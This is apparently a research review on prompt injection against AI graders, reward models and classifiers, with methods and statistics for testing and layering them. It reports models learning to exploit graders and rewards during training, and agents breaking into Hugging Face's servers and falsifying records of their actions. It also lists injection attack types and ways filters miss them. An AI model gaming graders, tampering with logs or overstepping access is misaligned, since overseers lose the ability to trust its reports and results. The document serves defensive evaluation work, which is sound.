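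A model can act on such beliefs without mentioning them, so the researchers changed the beliefs and measured the effect on behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the ordinary way. The other learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = A − B,

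where A is how often the model writes the compact form when it believes that the grader prefers it, and B is how often it does so when it believes that the leadership prefers it. A model that merely finds the compact form more memorable after reading about it should have a gap near zero, because both copies read about it equally often.

The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed small. The pattern also appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish the task only by using it. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed graders rewarded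 honesty or finishing the task.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to exploit its rewards. The trained version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The o3 results still come from a single run of an older model that OpenAI did not release in that form. They show that reinforcement learning can produce this tendency, but not how common it is in released models. They also don't show a model writing instructions to a grader.

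Evidence from Anthropic's models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues report that, according to the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. They also report that the card for Fable 5 describes a model that increasingly tracks whether it can exploit its environment for reward. Being aware of a grader is very different from trying to inject instructions into its prompt, but it removes one reason to expect such attempts to be rare. It would also make exposure harder to audit, because a model could tailor its text to a grader that the audit did not include.

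In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attempting a benchmark of hacking tasks broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked. It also found that they looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions because they wrongly believed that a model would read those records. Any claim that the agents wrote prompt injections for this imagined grader is conjecture. In the successful tampering that METR describes, the record showed one command while the agent ran another.

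### A classifier as the reward

A small classifier can't follow an instruction in an answer, so replacing the grader with one would stop that kind of exploit from earning reward. But the exposure formula applies to any source of reward. A classifier that wrongly accepts some pattern 60% of the time would reinforce that pattern as much as a grader with the same weakness.

Developers have long used a close relative of the classifier in training. A reward model learns from pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred, and then gives any new answer a single number. If it gives two answers the scores a and b, the usual formula for the probability that the answer with score a is the better one is

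1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

Reward models take no written instructions, though many are much larger than the small classifiers discussed so far. They are easy to over-optimise. As Lyu and colleagues recount, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that the gap between a reward model's score and the answers' true quality grows as training optimises the score more strongly.

Ackermann and colleagues ran into the same problem. They trained three Qwen2.5 models to follow everyday instructions, using reward models that had learned from GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences, and then had GPT-4.1-Nano compare the results with reference answers. Unrestrained training left the smallest model's win rate unchanged at 12.8% and raised the next model's from 20.6% to 21.7%. With gradient regularisation, they reached 18.5% and 29.2%. The largest model rose from 26.3% to 44.2% without restraint and to 59.2% with gradient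 regularisation. The comparison relies on a language model's preferences, so it may miss some exploits. Still, unrestrained training gave poor results even though the reward models could not follow instructions.

*Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO learned to exploit a fixed scorer built on DistilBERT, a small encoder.

The evidence for a specialised checker comes from xVerify, one of the seven graders Lyu and colleagues tested. It is a half-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to label answers as correct or incorrect. It accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and the models trained against it didn't adopt any of the patterns in the six runs that used it as the reward. But xVerify is a language model that receives a written prompt, so a lack of instructions can't explain this result. Its training for one narrow task seems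 a likelier explanation, as it was for the Master-RM graders that Zhao and colleagues trained to reject near-empty answers.

A classifier's score may even make exploitation easier. When a grader returns only pass or fail, an exploit that almost works gets no reward. If the reward is the classifier's probability, an answer that raises it from 0.20 to 0.25 has an advantage over the rest of its group, so training can reinforce it. Using only the classifier's label removes these small steps, but then the model gets the same kind of feedback as it would from a pass-or-fail grader.

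Developers can teach a classifier or reward model to reject new exploits as they appear by retraining it on the graded model's latest answers. Ackermann and colleagues note that this can be costly because somebody has to label those answers. If a language-model grader labels them, its mistakes enter the reward again.

If an operator uses the same classifier as a reward and later as a safety gate, training will have favoured text that the classifier accepts, including any harmful text that it wrongly accepts. The false-pass rate that the operator measured before training would then no longer apply to the text that reaches the gate.

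## How to test a grader and combine it with a classifier

A grader's resistance to injection depends on its model, prompt and parser together, so an operator has to test the exact combination that will be used, on texts like those authors will submit.

### A paired test

A suitable test runs as follows:

1. Collect answers that people have already graded, including some that should pass and some that should fail.
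2. Grade each answer twice, once as it stands and once with an attack inserted.
3. Grade further copies that contain a harmless instruction or a quoted attack.
4. If software will search for effective attacks, let it practise on one set of answers and measure the result on another.
5. Repeat every grading several times.
6. Run the whole test again with each defence under consideration, including the answers that contain no attack.

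The clean copy matters because a grader can return the verdict an attacker wants for unrelated reasons. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long inputs, includes a no-attack condition to check for this. On its email task, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from DeepSeek met the attacker's goal 2% of the time with no injection.

The harmless copies show whether the grader scores innocent authors unfairly, such as a student who quotes an injection in an essay on computer security. They also control for the length and position of the added text. If a harmless sentence in the same place raises the score as much as the attack does, the grader is probably not following the injected instructions.

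Keeping practice answers separate from test answers guards against luck. In each search, Gros and Gleave tried seven texts on 20 questions and kept the best one. The highest of seven measured success rates is usually above that text's true rate, even if all seven texts are equally good, so they measured the chosen text on fresh questions.

The result also depends on how the operator combines repeated gradings. *SecOPD* (2026), which proposes an injection defence, used two Gemini models to decide whether each attack had succeeded. Each model checked three times, and an attack counted as successful only if all six replies were "yes". This rule filters out occasional wrong "yes" replies, but a single wrong "no" cancels a real success. If each check detected a real success 95% of the time, independently, all six would do so only 74% of the time, and the defence would look better than it was.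 Averaging the repeated gradings avoids this.

Defences can also change a grader's verdicts on clean answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a longer grading prompt cut GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 99.6% to 83.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 99.6% to 82.3%. With each model, about 16% of the verdicts went from pass to fail. A long warning about injections could have the same effect, which would also lower the attack success rate, because a grader that fails more answers of every kind fails more attacks. An operator who tested only attacked answers would mistake this strictness for resistance to injection.

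People should also inspect a sample of the successful attacks, because the inserted text may have changed the correct verdict. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, wrapped harmful responses in harmless text until graders passed them, then had two annotators check 80 of the results. All 80 were still harmful, but in two cases a refusal at the start of the response had misled one of the annotators, as it had misled the graders.

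### Four measures

Let sᵢ be the score of answer i without the attack and sᵢ′ its score with the attack, for n answers. The four measures are

mean score shift = (1/n) × Σ(sᵢ′ − sᵢ)

flip rate = answers that fail when clean and pass when attacked / answers that fail when clean

attack success rate = attacked answers that get the verdict the attacker wanted / attacked answers

false-alarm rate = harmless texts rejected or flagged / harmless texts.

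The mean score shift suits essays and other work graded on a wide scale, but increases and decreases cancel out. A grader that follows half of the injections and lowers the score for the other half could have a mean shift of zero.

The flip rate isolates the effect of the attack, whereas the attack success rate includes answers that the grader would have passed anyway. If a grader accepts a share b of bad answers when they are clean, flips on a share f of the others, and never turns a pass into a fail, then

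attack success rate = b + (1 − b)f.

With b = 0.20 and f = 0.25, the attack success rate is 40%, but half of that is not due to the injection. When b is zero, the attack success rate equals f. The graders that Gros and Gleave tested on GSM8K had a b of almost zero.

A flip rate can rest on very few items if the grader is poor to begin with. Gao reports that wrappers reversed 100% of Qwen2.5-3B's correct "harmful" verdicts, but the model had recognised only 6% of the harmful responses, so the 100% refers to just 16 responses.

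### What a small test cannot rule out

*Students Are Adversaries* (Tuszynski, 2026) describes a test of a quiz grader with twelve attacks, two each of six kinds: direct instructions, claims of authority, role-play, answers that restate the rubric, instructions hidden in formatting, and appeals for sympathy. None of the answers contained anything correct. With a plain prompt that didn't mention attacks, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all twelve. Tuszynski concludes that such first-generation attacks don't fool the model.

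Twelve rejections are weaker evidence than they seem. If the true attack success rate is f and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in twelve is (1 − f)¹². The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22.

So at 95% confidence, the test is compatible with a success rate of up to about 22%. For larger tests, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts:

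| Attempts, none successful | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A bound of 1% may be enough for a benchmark, but an attacker who can query a gate repeatedly could still have a 50% chance of success within 69 independent attempts.

Small tests are even worse at comparing graders. With the same plain prompt, the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted one of the twelve answers, one that restated the rubric. After Tuszynski added a warning that the answer was untrusted, it accepted none. He infers that the smaller model lacks the larger one's robustness and that the warning makes up the difference. Both claims may be true, but they rest on one answer. One success in twelve is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 34%, and a difference of one success could easily be chance. Tuszynski acknowledges that the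 twelve cases cover a range of attacks but don't test each kind in depth.

The bounds also assume that the attempts are independent and resemble later attacks. Grading 30 answers ten times each produces 300 verdicts, but if the grader always gives an answer the same verdict, they count as only 30, and the bound is 9.5%. Similarly, the roughly 40,000 gradings by Wanjura and colleagues measure the effect of their two injected texts precisely, but those texts are only two examples of what a student might write. An operator who can run 300 gradings will usually learn more from testing 30 wordings on ten answers each than from testing one wording on 300 answers.

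### What a flip rate does to a benchmark

A flip rate matters to a benchmark only as far as wrong answers contain injections. Let p be the true pass rate, q the share of failing answers that contain an injection, and f the flip rate. If the grader makes no other errors, the measured pass rate is

p + (1 − p)qf.

The table uses p = 0.60 and f = 0.28, the success rate of searched attacks on GPT-5.4 when it graded GSM8K answers with everything in a single message.

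| Failing answers with an injection (q) | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.601 |
| 10% | 0.611 |
| 100% | 0.712 |

On a benchmark of 2,500 questions, the distortion stays below the sampling error of about one percentage point until about 9% of failing answers contain an injection. Injections in a few answers therefore barely affect the score, even with a grader this weak. But a model that has learned to put one in every answer would gain 11 points, enough to change a ranking.

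Statistical correction can help if the operator uses the right sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having both people and the grader assess a calibration set. This gives the grader's sensitivity, q₁, the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity, q₀, the share of wrong answers it fails. The measured pass rate m is then q₁p + (1 − q₀)(1 − p), which rearranges to

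p = (m + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose every wrong answer contains an injection and m is 0.712. If the calibration set contains the same injections, the operator finds q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0.72, and the formula returns the true value, 0.60. If the calibration set contains no injections, q₀ appears to be 1 and the formula returns 0.712 unchanged.

For the same reason, a single calibration set may not work for every model in a ranking, because some models may more often write text that sways the grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that researchers must justify sharing one set between models. It also recommends reporting the set's size, the grader's error rates, and which sources of randomness the confidence intervals cover.

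### A classifier in front of a grader

An operator can also screen answers with a small classifier and send only the unflagged ones to the grader. Suppose that 10,000 answers deserve to fail and 100 of them contain an injection. A classifier that catches 90% of injections and raises false alarms on 2% of other answers would sort them like this:

| | With an injection | Without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
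| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |

Only 31% of the flags are right. If the grader flips on 28% of injections, it would make 28 false passes without the classifier. With the classifier in place, and careful people reviewing every flag, the number is

100 × 0.10 × (flip rate among the injections that the classifier misses).

If the two systems' errors are independent, that flip rate is still 28%, and about three false passes remain. If the errors coincide, so that the grader follows exactly the injections the classifier misses, ten remain.

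The operator doesn't know in advance which answers deserve to fail, so the screening also has to cover correct answers. With a true pass rate of 60%, the 10,000 failing answers would come with 15,000 passing ones. A 2% false alarm rate on the passing answers would add 300 flags, so 90 of the 588 total flags would be right. If the operator automatically failed every flagged answer, the measured pass rate would fall by 1.2 percentage points. The 28 false passes would have raised it by only 0.1 points, so automatic failure would distort the pass rate about ten times as much as the attacks. Human review would avoid this distortion, but it would take 49 hours at five minutes per flagged answer.

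Evidence on whether errors coincide is mixed. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested three filters: a check for text to which a small language model assigns unusually high or low probability, a list of suspicious phrases, and a RoBERTa classifier. Individually, the filters missed 58%, 64% and 68% of searched attacks. Combining them helped, but much less than it would have if their errors had been independent. Together they missed 42% of searched attacks instead of 25%, and 18.5% of the simplest injections instead of 6%.

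Gao's comparison is more encouraging. Harmless wrappers reversed between 57% and 100% of three small graders' correct "harmful" verdicts, but only 3.4% of those from a dedicated classifier in the HarmBench benchmark. Errors that differ this much favor a layered design. But the classifier is a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter language model, so the result may not carry over to small encoders. An attack that used the classifier's published weights also reversed 21 of 30 correct and confident "harmful" verdicts. Gao did not test whether the same attack texts would fool the graders.

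In the exam-grading study by Li, Filippov and colleagues, the grader's and the classifier's errors partly coincided. Invented grading examples raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores more often than any other attack, and PIGuard also missed them most often.

An operator can measure this for a particular pair by running both systems on the same attacks and counting the texts that get past both. If the attacker can try repeatedly, the test has to search for attacks on the combined system, because the attacker will favour texts that both pass the classifier and sway the grader. Until then, it is safer to assume ten false passes than three, and even ten is too low if the attacker's search also reduces the classifier's 90% detection rate.

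### Cleaning the text and keeping a record

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design for public funding agencies that combines several protections. Applicants should not know the rubric well enough to write for it, but they and outside auditors should be able to check that the agency applied the declared rubric to the submitted application.

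The system first computes a hash of the submitted file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then extracts the visible text and section structure, discards hidden layers, comments and metadata, and removes invisible characters. It also screens for phrases that resemble instructions to a grader, records whatever it finds in a sanitisation report, and hashes the cleaned text.

The grader runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that hardware isolates even from the machine's operators. The hardware signs a statement of which model, rubric and prompt the environment loaded. An auditor can compare this statement with a list the agency published in advance. The final record links the two hashes, the configuration, the time and the grader's output. A human panel receives the record with the original proposal and makes the funding decision.

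The sanitisation report is the most useful idea here for other operators. If software silently deletes an injection, nobody learns that the applicant tried one, and an applicant whose legitimate text was deleted can't prove it. Keeping both the original and sanitised text allows someone to check for either problem. Flagging a suspicious phrase instead of failing the proposal also protects applicants who study prompt injection and have to quote examples.

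Cleaning out hidden text also deletes captions for blind readers and other legitimate material that software stores out of sight. It does not remove visible text, such as an instruction to the grader or a claim that an expert panel has already approved the project. Bicakci accepts that no set of rules can list every hiding place.

Secrecy also gives less protection than the proposal suggests, because applicants can practise on a different model. This weakens Bicakci's argument that applicants can't systematically exploit a model they can't observe. In Maloyan and Namiot's experiments, attacks developed on open models worked on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus between 22% and 35% of the time.

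Bicakci presents no measurements of accuracy, resistance to injections or running costs, and states that the signed record can't certify that an evaluation was fair or correct. A grader that followed an injection would produce a valid record of having done so. The record would still help an investigator reconstruct what happened, provided the agency didn't control the published list alone. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the list.

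### Exact checks and shorter inputs

When a program can verify an answer by comparing numbers or running tests on code, instructions embedded in the answer cannot change the result. However, the program can reject correct answers that come in an unexpected form. As the figures from Gupta and Joshi showed, it rejects a moderate number of correct answers in mathematics, but too many on open science questions for this method to be practical.

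One compromise is to run the exact check first and send only the mismatches to a grader. The grader can then accept correct answers with unusual wording, but this does not protect against injections, because every wrong answer is a mismatch and still reaches the grader.

The compromise works better if the operator also withholds text that the grader doesn't need to reach a verdict. A benchmark could require a final answer in a separate field of, say, 50 characters and show the grader only that field and the reference answer. This leaves little room for invented examples or a false history of approval. Very short text can still fool a grader, as Zhao and colleagues showed with near-empty answers, but one of their graders improved greatly when they withheld the question. However, a grader that sees only the final answer can't give credit for good reasoning or notice when a right answer has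 a wrong derivation. For essays, the grader has to assess the reasoning, so the operator can withhold little.

Tuszynski's quiz grader limits the model's output instead. The model outputs only whether the answer meets each criterion, and ordinary code adds up the marks. So an injection can't produce a score outside the scale, and one that affects a single criterion gains only that criterion's marks. But an injection that makes the model output "met" for every criterion still earns full marks.

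### Panels of graders

Graders from different developers seem likely to make different mistakes, so a text that fools one might not fool the others. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests with older models, attacks succeeded 25% to 74% of the time against single graders, 15% to 27% against mixed panels of five, and 10% to 19% against mixed panels of seven.

These figures need caution. The study describes only five models and doesn't explain its panel of seven. The searched attack succeeded against the five individual graders between 43% and 74% of the time. If it had fooled each one independently at those rates, it would have fooled a majority of the five about 66% of the time, but the reported figure is 26.8%. The researchers may have tuned each attack to one grader, making it less effective against the others. If so, an attacker who tuned a text against the whole panel would do better. *Evaluating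 and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* gives the same figure for five graders, but it appears to reuse the same data.

Research on ordinary mistakes suggests that panels contain less independent judgement than their size implies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item. The effective number of independent votes among k graders is

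k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent graders. However many similar models an operator added, the number could never exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

All nine graders were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member was 71.8% accurate. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Human annotators also disagreed on some of these items, so some apparent errors may be defensible readings, but the correlation also appeared on a test of preferences between answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten graders were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove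 the shared errors.

Agreement within a panel of graders can't reveal an error that they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this by substitution in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If every grader overrates answers with headings by one point, the scores are the same as accurate graders would give if those answers really were one point better. Nobody can distinguish the two cases from the scores alone, so the operator needs an outside measurement, such as an exact check or human grading. Averaging the graders' scores doesn't reduce the shared error, so a search for high-scoring answers can exploit it.

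A panel can still do much better than one weak grader. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents, compared automatic graders with human consensus on whether an attack had succeeded. Corrected for chance, agreement with the humans was 0.92 out of 1 for a panel and 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini alone, which tended to miss successful attacks. Kohli's results suggest that the operator should also compare a panel with the best single grader available, which costs much less to run.

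The voting rule determines how many members of a panel an attacker has to fool. If two members resist an injection and score a text 2 out of 10, while a third follows it and gives 10, the average rises to 4.7 but the median stays at 2. A gate could instead require every member to approve, but this would increase false alarms. If each of five members wrongly rejected 2% of harmless texts, independently, the gate would reject nearly 10% of them. Correlated errors would reduce those false alarms, but would also make it more likely that one attack gets past all five members.
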